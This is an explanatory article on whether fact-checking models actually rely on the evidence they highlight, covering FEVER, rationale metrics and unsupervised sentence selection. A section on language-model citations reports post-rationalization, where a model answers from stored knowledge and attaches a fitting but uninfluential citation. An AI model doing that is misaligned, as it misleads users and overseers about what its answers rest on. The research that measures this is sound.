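# Testing Whether a Fact-Checking Model Relied on the Evidence It Highlights

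## What does it mean for highlighted evidence to be plausible or faithful?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge written claims against documents. The model that does the judging, called the verifier, takes in a claim and some evidence and outputs a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). NEI means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. Many systems also highlight a sentence or a few words of the evidence as the reason for the verdict, and users naturally take the highlight as an explanation. Whether they should depends on its plausibility and its faithfulness, and a highlight can have either property without the other. Plausibility is how closely the highlight matches what people regard as the evidence. Faithfulness is how well it identifies the input that the verdict depended on.

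### From claim to verdict

In the usual system, a retriever searches a large collection for documents related to the claim, a selector picks the few sentences that seem most relevant, and a verifier compares those sentences with the claim and outputs a verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set this pattern. Its retriever and selector used TF-IDF, which scores word overlap and gives rare words more weight. For each claim, they kept the five best documents, then the five best sentences, and passed those sentences to a trained classifier.

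*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval followed by verification the dominant paradigm, though it also describes newer agentic systems in which the verifier can request another search when its confidence is low. In its experiments, replacing retrieved documents with human-marked evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 language models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Many wrong verdicts therefore originate in retrieval, and experiments on highlights often bypass this step by giving the verifier a document that already contains the answer.

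FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is also the name of the dataset that Thorne and colleagues released with their pipeline. It contains 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered them, for instance by negating a claim, swapping one entity for another or making the statement more specific. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence gave each claim one of the three labels. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. These sentences are the gold evidence, which NEI claims don't have.

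The annotators had to judge claims without using their own knowledge. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim that Shakira is Canadian. A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer seems to refute it, but a person can hold two citizenships, so they advised the label NEI (not enough info) unless the page contained more explicit evidence.

FEVER counts a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of gold evidence. The original pipeline reached 50.91% accuracy on the verdict alone and 31.87% under this joint rule, so for about a fifth of the test claims it gave the right label without a complete set of gold evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser joint score that requires only one gold sentence. Neither score measures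 whether the verdict depended on the evidence, so a system gets full credit even if it returns the right sentences but reaches the right verdict without using them.

### Four marriages

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) illustrates the task with the FEVER claim that the actress Joan Crawford has had four marriages, for which the correct verdict is "supported". The document is a passage about Crawford's life, and two of its sentences each settle the claim. The first, called the count sentence here, is "Crawford married four times." The second, the divorce sentence, reports that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with the death of her husband Alfred Steele, for a total of four. The neighbouring sentences describe a public appearance in 1974, after which Crawford withdrew from public life, and her acrimonious relations with her two older children.

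Glockner and colleagues took the example from a reduced version of FEVER that has no NEI claims and pairs every claim with a relevant document. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues prepared that version for *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence. *ERASER* uses "rationale" to mean a snippet of the input that supports an output. A rationale can be a whole sentence, such as the count sentence, or only the words "four times" inside it.

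Some models learn from human marks how to pick rationales. A rationale is unsupervised if the model that produced it was never trained on human marks at that level of detail. For example, FEVER's annotators marked sentences but not single words, so a model trained on their marks can produce supervised sentence rationales and unsupervised word rationales for the same claim. Glockner and colleagues regard unsupervised rationales as the more trustworthy explanations, because the model selects them only for their use in reaching the verdict. Training on human marks adds a second objective, agreement with the annotators, and a model may get better at this with little change in what its verdicts depend on.

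### Where highlights come from

Several methods compute a highlight for an existing verifier. The one that needs the least computation highlights the words with large attention weights, the numbers a neural network uses to mix information from different words. DeYoung and colleagues explain that the network has usually blended each word's representation with those of its neighbours before it applies the weights, so a large weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else. Another method uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. Gradients have a clear mathematical meaning, but they can behave in counterintuitive ways and require access to the model's internals.

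LIME needs no such access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain individual predictions from any classifier. It generates many variants of the input, collects the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes how features with large coefficients then count as important. SHAP belongs to a family of methods built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words, and a word's score estimates its marginal contribution across different groupings of the input words (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

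Other designs build the highlight into the decision. In a select-then-predict model, one component chooses some text and passes only that text to a second component, which outputs the verdict. Glockner and colleagues use a single network for both jobs. It pairs the claim with each sentence of the document separately, and once with no sentence at all, then takes its verdict from the highest-scoring pairing, so no other sentence can contribute to that verdict. They caution that the rationale is faithful only at the sentence level, since parts of the chosen sentence may be irrelevant to the model. If the model highlights the divorce sentence, its verdict may have depended on the count of three and one, or just on the word "marriages" appearing in both claim and sentence. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that calling a model "inherently interpretable"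 is a claim that needs testing like any other.

A masker is a second model trained to change the verifier's verdict to NEI by hiding as few evidence words as possible, and the words it hides are the highlight.

With large language models, developers can skip all this and prompt for the verdict together with the numbers of the sentences that justify it. This doesn't guarantee that the cited sentences influenced the verdict, because the model can also answer from parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights during training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for an answer from parametric knowledge with a fitting citation attached. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that such a citation can be correct without having influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization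 in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

### Scoring agreement with people

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, so measuring it directly would require asking people about each explanation. Researchers usually compare the highlight with gold evidence instead, and Sun calls this agreement a proxy for plausibility.

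The comparison uses three numbers. Precision is the share of the highlighted sentences that are gold. Recall is the share of the gold sentences that the model highlighted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a verifier highlights three sentences of the Crawford document: the count sentence, the one about 1974 and the one about the children. One of the three is gold, so precision is 1/3. The document has two gold sentences and the verifier found one, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If the document had twenty sentences and the verifier highlighted all of them, recall would be perfect and precision 0.10, but F1 would be only 0.18, where a plain average would give 0.55. Word-level highlights are scored the same way, with words in place of sentences.

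The Crawford document also shows how recall and F1 can understate the quality of a highlight. A verifier that highlights only the count sentence has given enough evidence to judge the claim, yet its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67 because it left out the divorce sentence. Glockner and colleagues avoid this by scoring each highlight against the single gold rationale it most resembles, which raises recall and F1 to 1. Systems that must return a fixed number of sentences can lose precision instead. Thorne and colleagues' pipeline returned five sentences for every claim, so its precision could not exceed 0.20 on a claim with one gold sentence. On the test set, it scored 10.79% precision, 45.89% recall and 17.47% F1. A low F1 can thus reflect the number of sentences a system has to return as well as poor selection.

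### Right sentence, wrong reason

Agreement with gold evidence leaves faithfulness open. Imagine four verifiers that all return the correct verdict on the Crawford claim:

| Highlighted sentence | What the verdict depended on | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count sentence | The count sentence | Yes | Yes |
| The count sentence | The wording of the claim | Yes | No |
| The sentence about Crawford's children | The sentence about Crawford's children | No | Yes |
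| The sentence about 1974 | Parametric knowledge about Crawford | No | No |

The highlight on the children looks absurd, but a developer could learn a lot from it. It exposes a verifier that treats any mention of family as a sign of marriage and will go wrong on other claims. The highlight on the count sentence is more likely to mislead, because it looks the same whether or not the verdict depended on it. Wallat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a language model is asked for Germany's capital, answers Berlin, and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The output would be identical whether the model used the document or already had the answer in its weights and matched a document to it afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will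 reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

A model can easily reach verdicts on FEVER from the claim's wording alone. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same label. The way annotators made false claims explains much of this result. In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 88% of those of "failed to" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims were refuted. To check whether world knowledge was the cause instead, Schuster and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier with either pretrained or random word representations. Its accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained ones and 54.1% with the random ones, and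 they concluded from this small drop that world knowledge was not the main reason.

The shortcut is more accurate when NEI claims are left out, as in the version of FEVER that includes the Crawford example. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 79.09% accuracy when given only the claim and 92.24% when also given the evidence. A verifier could therefore highlight sentences by word overlap, base its verdict on the claim alone, and still be right nearly four times in five.

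These figures prove that a shortcut exists, but not that verifiers use it when they are also given evidence. To test that, Schuster and colleagues took a set of FEVER claim-evidence pairs and wrote a counterpart for each. The new claim and evidence had the same relation to each other as the originals but stated a contrary fact, so pairing either claim with the other's evidence reverses the verdict. Every claim then appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, and its wording alone predicts the verdict no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, and that of the leading system from the FEVER competition fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Some of the drop may come from the handwritten sentences being unusual in other ways, but people had little trouble with them. Two annotators agreed with the labels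 in 94% of a sample.

The shortcut is not confined to those older verifiers or to FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues tested a claim-only classifier that uses little more than word counts on four newer or more specialised datasets. It beat random guessing on all of them, by 6.5 to 26.7 points of macro-F1, which is F1 averaged equally over the labels. Language models can also do without the evidence by relying on parametric knowledge, and Deng and colleagues found that they often keep their verdict after the sentences they cited are removed. Adding evidence can even lower accuracy. On a dataset of climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues found that the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell by 19.4 points when they added retrieved documents and changed nothing else. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier used the documents or sentences it was given.

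### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot identify faithful highlights by inspecting them. Anyone who understood a model well enough to say what its prediction depended on would not need an explanation. Since nobody understands a model that well, a person who approves of a highlight is judging it as evidence for the claim, which is a judgment of plausibility. For the same reason, annotators cannot mark faithful highlights for a model to learn from.

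Comparing highlights with gold evidence does not help establish whether they are faithful either, because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Gold evidence is what people think should settle a claim. When a verifier goes wrong, the faithful highlight may well be a sentence that no annotator would choose. The Crawford marks, for example, are the same for every verifier run on the claim, so they cannot show which sentence a particular verifier used.

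Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a subtler test, which checks whether people make better decisions when they have the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the content-word highlights more and make better decisions, even though all of the highlights would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

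The argument does not cover cases that researchers construct so that they know beforehand what a model must have computed. In those cases, they can check explanations against the known computation. Sun describes test sets of this kind for models that write out their reasoning, but notes that the known answer applies to the constructed task and may not carry over to others.

The more common approach is ablation, which means removing or hiding part of the input to see whether the output changes, without using human opinions of the highlight. Two standard measures are comprehensiveness, the fall in the verifier's confidence when researchers remove the rationale, and sufficiency, the fall when they keep only the rationale. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests rely on the assumption, which they report without endorsing, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each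 other. This assumption fits the Crawford document poorly, because what the count sentence adds may depend on whether the divorce sentence is also there.

### A matter of degree

By 2020, much of the research on faithfulness looked for a case where an explanation method misdescribed the model, then declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because such a case can nearly always be found. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it leaves something out, and for some input the omission will matter. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Because every method fails this test, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

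They ask instead for graded measures that could show when a method is faithful enough to be useful, though they leave others to develop them. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a highlighting method might be adequate for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that users could rely on the explanation of one verdict without trusting the method everywhere.

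Faithfulness can be a matter of degree even for a single verdict. Suppose a verifier that chooses only between supported and refuted gives supported a probability of 0.80 when it sees the Crawford claim alone, and 0.95 when it also sees the highlighted count sentence. The sentence raised the probability by 0.15, but the claim's wording, or whatever the model had stored about Crawford, had already raised it by 0.30 from an even split. Because the sentence contributed to the verdict but doesn't fully account for it, neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" describes the highlight accurately.

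## How good is the human-marked evidence used as the standard?

Precision, recall and F1 measure how closely a model's highlighted evidence matches the gold evidence, which is taken as the right answer. In FEVER, the gold evidence is whatever an annotator marked in a few minutes. These marks are mostly correct, but they omit a good deal of valid evidence and show less about the annotator's judgment than the term "gold evidence" suggests.

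### How FEVER's annotators worked

Thorne and colleagues had a team of 50 native speakers of US English, 25 of whom only wrote claims. When labelling a claim, annotators saw the introduction to the Wikipedia page on its main subject, along with the introductions to the pages that page linked to. They could add any other page by entering its address. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

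Under the guideline, annotators had to imagine having only the sentences they had selected, and ask whether these gave them strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They therefore had to find enough evidence to judge the claim, but not all of it.

To check the labels, Thorne and colleagues had five people label each of 7,506 claims and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

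κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

FEVER's kappa was 0.6841, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at the level of chance. With the mix of labels in FEVER's training set, two people would agree by chance about 40% of the time, so this kappa corresponds to agreement roughly 81% of the time. It measures agreement on whether a claim is supported, refuted or NEI, not on which sentences count as evidence.

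In a separate check of the sentences, expert "super-annotators" took a random 1% of the data and, with no suggested time limit, searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against their selections, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so what they marked was nearly always valid, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. Most of the low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which the super-annotator added 34 sentences, mainly from lists of films.

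Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong label. In most of the faulty examples, the label was right but the marked sentences were not enough to justify it, so some gold evidence fails even the guideline's test.

### What missing evidence does to a model's score

A verifier loses precision when it highlights a valid sentence that nobody marked. The super-annotator figures give a rough estimate of the loss. If a model returned exactly the sentences the super-annotators chose, scoring it against the ordinary marks would swap the precision and recall figures, giving 72.36% precision and 95.42% recall. Its F1 would be about 82%, even though every sentence it returned was good evidence. Most of the loss would come from claims like the one about Akshay Kumar, and hardly any from claims that only one sentence can settle.

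Glockner and colleagues score each highlight against the closest gold rationale, but a valid sentence outside all the marked rationales still counts as an error.

Thorne and colleagues examined 961 test predictions that had the wrong label or the wrong evidence. In 210 of them, the pipeline had retrieved valid new evidence. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the human-marked evidence, sometimes because Wikipedia contradicted itself. For example, two pages gave Pakistan different ranks for the size of its economy.

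A larger check followed the first FEVER competition, when organisers and volunteers from the competing teams judged sentences that the systems had returned for 618 claims. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the annotators' evidence as "often incomplete" and reports that the check found 308 new sets of evidence, 280 of them single sentences, for claims already labelled supported or refuted. The check also found 87 NEI claims that the new evidence supported or refuted. A system that had returned the right verdict and a valid sentence for one of those claims would have scored nothing for it. These counts overstate the problem for FEVER as a whole, because the organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, and such claims are more likely to have faulty marks.

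Thorne and colleagues knew from the start that marking all the evidence was not feasible. They argued that the marks were good enough for automatic scoring during development, but recommended that people check a system's apparent errors before anyone relied on its precision. Researchers have since used language models to add missing evidence. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports ambiguous and wrongly labelled items in newer fact-verification datasets, even after the removal of unverifiable statements.

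### Are FEVER's marks comprehensive?

Marks are comprehensive if they cover all the evidence in the document. Incomplete marks can distort removal tests as well as precision. Suppose an annotator had marked only the count sentence in the Crawford document. A researcher who removed it and saw no change in the verdict might conclude that the verifier hadn't used the evidence, when it had relied on the divorce sentence instead.

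Researchers disagree about whether FEVER's rationales are comprehensive. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues list them among those that are comprehensive "(more or less)" by default. Glockner and colleagues, using the same version of the dataset, say in a footnote that FEVER has no comprehensive rationale annotations.

The first view has some support. *ERASER* keeps only claims whose evidence lies in a single document, and those documents average about 12 sentences, so much of what the super-annotators found elsewhere on Wikipedia is irrelevant. DeYoung and colleagues also had members of their team mark evidence in 24 FEVER documents and compared the result with the existing marks. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, was 0.854, the highest of the six datasets they checked. But 24 documents is a small sample, a quarter of the next smallest in that comparison. High agreement is also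 weak evidence that the marks are complete unless the second annotators searched for every relevant sentence, because two people who each stop at the first sufficient sentence will often stop at the same one.

Glockner and colleagues are right. FEVER's annotators were told to find enough evidence, rather than all of it, and the one direct measurement of their recall was 72%. DeYoung and colleagues commissioned exhaustive marks for parts of three other datasets, but not for FEVER. Where they report the amount of marked text both ways, the exhaustive marks cover much more. The marked share rose from 7.5% to 19.1% on film reviews and from 1.4% to 4.5% on reports of clinical trials. The gap is probably smaller for FEVER, whose documents are much shorter, but nobody has measured it. FEVER's marks may be "more or less" exhaustive for a claim that one sentence on a short page settles, but an experiment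 should not assume this for the whole dataset.

### When a model beats the annotators

Gaps are one problem. Another is that competent annotators can choose different sentences and both be right. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIVERS*, measured this on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with abstracts of research papers. Two annotators worked independently on 151 claim-evidence pairs. Wadden and colleagues treated the first annotator's answers as gold and scored the second's as if they were a model's predictions, then compared the result with three systems of the time:

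| | F1 on the abstract's label | F1 on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 89.1 | 67.4 |
| MultiVerS | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Vert5erini | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| ParagraphJoint | 74.1 | 64.1 |

Two of the three systems had already passed the human level on sentences, but all three remained well below it on labels. The sentence score also requires the right label, which favored the annotator, yet the annotator still scored below those two systems. Wadden and colleagues conclude that experts tend to agree on whether an abstract supports a claim but may disagree about which sentences show it best.

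Training on thousands of marks probably taught the models the annotators' habits, such as which of two similar sentences to prefer, while the second annotator used their own judgment. Above the level of human agreement, a higher F1 may therefore show only that a model is better at imitating those habits, not that it is better than experts at finding evidence.

### What a mark leaves out

A mark shows where the answer is, but not how the annotator got from that text to the verdict. The divorce sentence in the Crawford document begins with "Her", so a reader needs the page title or an earlier sentence to know whose marriages it describes, and must then add three and one. The gold evidence contains neither step. FEVER's annotators could use the page title to work out what a pronoun referred to, but the interface did not record when they did so.

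In scientific text, too, marked sentences often need their context to justify the label. An annotator working with Wadden and colleagues examined the marked sentences for 128 SciFact claims and found that in 46 cases they justified the label only when read with the rest of the abstract. Wadden and colleagues give an example from another dataset, a sentence stating that no evidence discourages the use of ibuprofen. Only an earlier sentence shows that this refers to COVID-19.

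A mark also doesn't show whether the annotator used the sentence to reach a verdict or found it afterward. One annotator may read a sentence and conclude from it that the claim is true, while another decides after skimming the page and then looks for a sentence to cite. Both leave the same mark, so when a verifier's highlight matches it, the match shows only that the verifier found the right place.

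Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, nevertheless argue that matching the human-marked evidence means more in fact-checking than "plausibility" implies. They hold that human marks in such tasks identify the information a prediction requires, so finding it is a first step towards a correct verdict, and benchmarks are right to score it as part of the task. In a document about Joan Crawford, two sentences give the number of her marriages, and a verifier that selects neither has no adequate grounds in the text. In sentiment analysis, by contrast, a model that picks different phrases from the annotator may have equally good grounds, because a film review may express its opinion in a dozen places.

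The argument holds for a justified verdict, but a model can often reach a correct verdict from the claim alone. Atanasova and colleagues' model scored an F1 of 75.6 on FEVER verdicts when given only the claim, compared with 89.3 when given the document as well.

### Putting human marks through the removal tests

If human marks also described what models use, they should score well on the tests that researchers apply to machine-made highlights. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran such tests on six datasets, including FEVER, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They measured how far the confidence of several classifiers fell when they removed the human-marked text and when they kept only that text.

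The human marks often did poorly. In five of the six datasets, keeping only the marked text lowered RoBERTa's confidence more than it lowered that of simpler classifiers, although RoBERTa was more accurate. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotator marked a sentence beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997", but not the sentence before it, which names the album. A person who could see the page title would hardly need that earlier sentence, but the model's confidence in its verdict fell by 0.995 when it was given only the marked text.

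In other cases the problem was in the model. For a description of a man who sits on a couch and a claim that he is lying down, annotators had marked only the words "sits" and "laying". The model's confidence fell sharply when it was given only those words, apparently because it had not learned that they conflict. A bad score can therefore mean either that the marks leave something out or that the model fails to use what they contain, and the score alone does not show which.

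FEVER's human-marked evidence, or rationales, looked better when Carton and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence. Using accuracy, they rated human rationales as strong on FEVER and two other datasets, and poor on two more. They conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. FEVER's rationales are still a reasonable standard for where sufficient evidence lies.

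### How the instructions shape the marks

The marks also depend on who makes them and what the instructions say. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) paid crowd workers to mark important words in 100 film-review snippets and 100 common-sense questions. Among workers with an approval rating above 80%, about 17% of the annotations for the questions were blank, even though the instructions said that blank answers would be rejected. Among workers with a rating above 95%, the figure was 1.7%, but there was careless work at every approval level.

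They then chose reliable workers and changed only the instructions. Asked to mark words whose removal would make them less confident of the answer, workers marked 21% of the words in the film snippets. After seeing examples with long marked phrases, they marked 45%. This was enough to change which explanation method looked best. Chiang and Lee compared the marks with highlights from two gradient-based methods, using kappa:

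| Instructions to annotators | Gradient | Integrated Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal lowers your confidence | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Follow examples with long marked phrases | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The model and the highlighting methods were the same in both rows, but a researcher would call Integrated Gradient the more plausible method using the first set of marks and would choose the other method using the second.

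Chiang and Lee did not run this experiment on FEVER. They note that its annotation instructions are public, unlike those of some other *ERASER* datasets, but that there is little information on how its annotators were selected. FEVER's annotators marked whole sentences, which leaves less room for disagreement about boundaries than marking single words, so the effect on FEVER is probably weaker. The effect is a more serious concern for TLR-FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-checking datasets with word-level marks.

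## Do sentences chosen without supervision match the sentences people marked?

On FEVER, sentences chosen without supervision mostly match the ones people marked. In 2020, Glockner and colleagues trained a verifier on verdicts alone, and it still picked a marked sentence for about four claims in five. Its verdicts were as accurate as those of a model that read the whole document. Earlier attempts had done far worse on the same data. The chosen sentence may not explain the verdict, though, because the verifier also reads the claim.

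### Scoring a choice among alternatives

Sentence F1 here follows Glockner and colleagues in comparing the highlighted sentences with the closest gold rationale, so either of the two marked Crawford sentences gets full credit on its own. A verifier needs only one of them, and a faithful highlight would contain only the sentence it used. Scoring against both together would reward a verifier for highlighting a sentence that played no part in its verdict.

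The rule still penalises a highlight that leaves out necessary evidence. MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in *ERASER*, includes a question about what we see as lightning. One sentence of the document says that electrons are discharged, and the next says that we see this discharge as lightning. Neither sentence answers the question alone, so the two form a single gold rationale, and a highlight with only one of them has a recall of 1/2.

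However, under this rule, a verifier that highlights both Crawford sentences gets a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, although both are good evidence. This doesn't matter for a model that can choose only one sentence, but the rule would understate the performance of a model that tries to return everything relevant.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested newer language models that quote evidence for their answers. When a model missed the key evidence, the document usually contained other viable evidence, so most of these misses were only apparent.

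Sentence F1 doesn't account for the verdict, so Glockner and colleagues also report joint accuracy. Following FEVER's rule, this counts a prediction as correct only if the verdict is right and the highlighted sentences include a complete gold rationale. Joint accuracy is informative only for models that must limit how much they highlight, because highlighting the whole document would always include the gold evidence.

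Verdict accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model selected the sentence people had marked. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) trained select-then-predict models, then planted a misleading sentence in each FEVER document, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" for the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married. With the planted sentence at the start, their unsupervised model left out the marked sentence for 34% of the claims but still got about three quarters of those verdicts right.

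### Earlier selectors and a score of zero

The select-then-predict design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector picks individual words, and nobody tells it which words are good. Training minimises a combined cost:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected text)

The researchers set the strengths, λ₁ and λ₂, of the two penalties, which favour short selections made of whole phrases. Because each word is either selected or left out, ordinary gradient training can't adjust the selector directly. Lei and colleagues instead sampled selections and used each sample's training loss to estimate how to adjust the selector, a technique known as REINFORCE.

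Selecting words without supervision worked well on beer reviews. When the model predicted the rating for a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected were in sentences that people had labelled as about appearance. For words chosen by attention weights, the figure was 80.6%.

DeYoung and colleagues tested the same design on FEVER as a baseline in *ERASER*. Its verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 71.8, but its unsupervised rationales scored 0.000 for overlap with the human marks. By comparison, *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) reports a word-overlap F1 of 33.7 for keeping the whole document. The selector therefore kept almost none of the text people marked, and perhaps almost no text at all.

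The FEVER result is probably due to the claim's wording, which is enough for a verifier to get well over 70% of these verdicts right. Training penalizes each selected word, so the model may minimize its loss by selecting almost nothing. DeYoung and colleagues don't explain the FEVER result, though they attribute zeros on two other datasets to degenerate training. When they trained the selector on human marks, its overlap score rose to 23.4 but the verdict score rose only to 71.9. Better selections hardly improved the verdicts, which is consistent with the verifier relying on the claim. The model can't do this with beer reviews, which come with no claim, so it has to predict the rating from the review.

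The comparison with later models is not entirely fair because DeYoung and colleagues lacked the computing power to use BERT in this baseline on FEVER and used older word representations instead.

Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable. They replaced it with a smooth approximation of the choice to keep or drop each sentence, and set a target for the share of sentences to keep, which was 20% on FEVER. Training penalises selection probabilities that stray from the target, so the model can no longer minimise its loss by keeping nothing. The word-overlap F1 rose to 42.7, only nine points above keeping the whole document. The fixed target partly explains the low score. In a twelve-sentence document, it means keeping two or three sentences, so precision cannot exceed 1/2 on a claim with one gold sentence.

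### A verdict from every sentence

Glockner and colleagues avoid having to include or exclude each sentence during training. Their model predicts a verdict from each sentence separately, and another from the claim alone because some claims can be judged without evidence. It then learns which of these verdicts to rely on.

BERT gives each of these candidates one score for supported and one for refuted. The larger score is the candidate's confidence. Each candidate also has a loss, which is small if its scores favour the correct verdict and large if they favour the wrong one.

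The model then has to combine the losses. Multiplying each loss by its confidence would not work, because the model could push the total towards minus infinity just by making every confidence hugely negative. Glockner and colleagues therefore turn the confidences into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and forces them to add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ

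Here cᵢ is the confidence of candidate i. A lower temperature τ puts more of the weight on the candidate with the highest confidence.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for the Crawford claim partway through training, using τ = 1. The correct verdict is "supported".

| Candidate | Supported | Refuted | Confidence | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
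| Sentence about 1974 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Count sentence | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Divorce sentence | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Sentence about the children | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The total loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.50 if all five candidates had equal weight. The sentence about the children contributes the most to it. That sentence gives no information about how many times Crawford married, so the model can't easily learn to get the verdict right from it. The model can instead reduce the loss by lowering both of the sentence's scores, which lowers its weight. It can't do this for every candidate, because the weights must add up to 1. Over many claims, the model should therefore learn to give high confidence to the sentences that lead to correct verdicts.

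To judge a new claim, the model takes both its highlight and its verdict from the candidate with the highest confidence, which here is the count sentence.

Glockner and colleagues also trained a supervised version, adding a loss that rewards high confidence on the marked sentences and low confidence on the others.

### What the scores on FEVER mean

The results below are averages over three training runs, except for the pipeline's, which come from *ERASER*. The pipeline uses one BERT model, trained on the human marks, to choose a sentence and another to predict the verdict from that sentence.

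| | Verdict accuracy | Sentence F1 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the whole document | 90.2 | – | – |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | 87.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| One sentence, unsupervised | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| One sentence, supervised | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |

The unsupervised model was almost as accurate when it had to base its verdict on only one sentence. It also agreed with the annotators far more often than chance, since a random sentence from a twelve-sentence document would seldom be one they had marked. It scored 73.7 on *ERASER*'s word-overlap F1, compared with 42.7 for Paranjape and colleagues' selector.

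FEVER suits this method unusually well because a single sentence is enough evidence for 98.7% of the training claims. A model that must choose exactly one sentence therefore chooses the right number for almost all of them, even before training. Agreement with the marked sentences also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.1 for the supervised model.

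Based on its joint accuracy, the unsupervised model gave the right verdict on about 18% of all claims without selecting a complete gold rationale. By a rough estimate from the averages, its verdict was right about 92% of the time when it chose a marked sentence and about 85% of the time when it chose any other.

The 85% has two obvious explanations with opposite implications. The chosen sentence may be good evidence that nobody marked, which is common in FEVER. Or the sentence may be nearly irrelevant and the verdict may come from the claim. The scores don't show which is true, so someone would have to read the sentences the model chose.

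A small amount of supervision closes most of the gap between the model's choices and the annotators'. In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used the human marks for 10% of the training examples. They taught a separate model to recognise whether a sentence supports or contradicts a claim, then used its output in place of human marks to train the selector. The selector's sentence F1 on FEVER was 80.1, compared with 83.4 for one trained on all the marks and 38.9 for their run of Paranjape and colleagues' unsupervised method.

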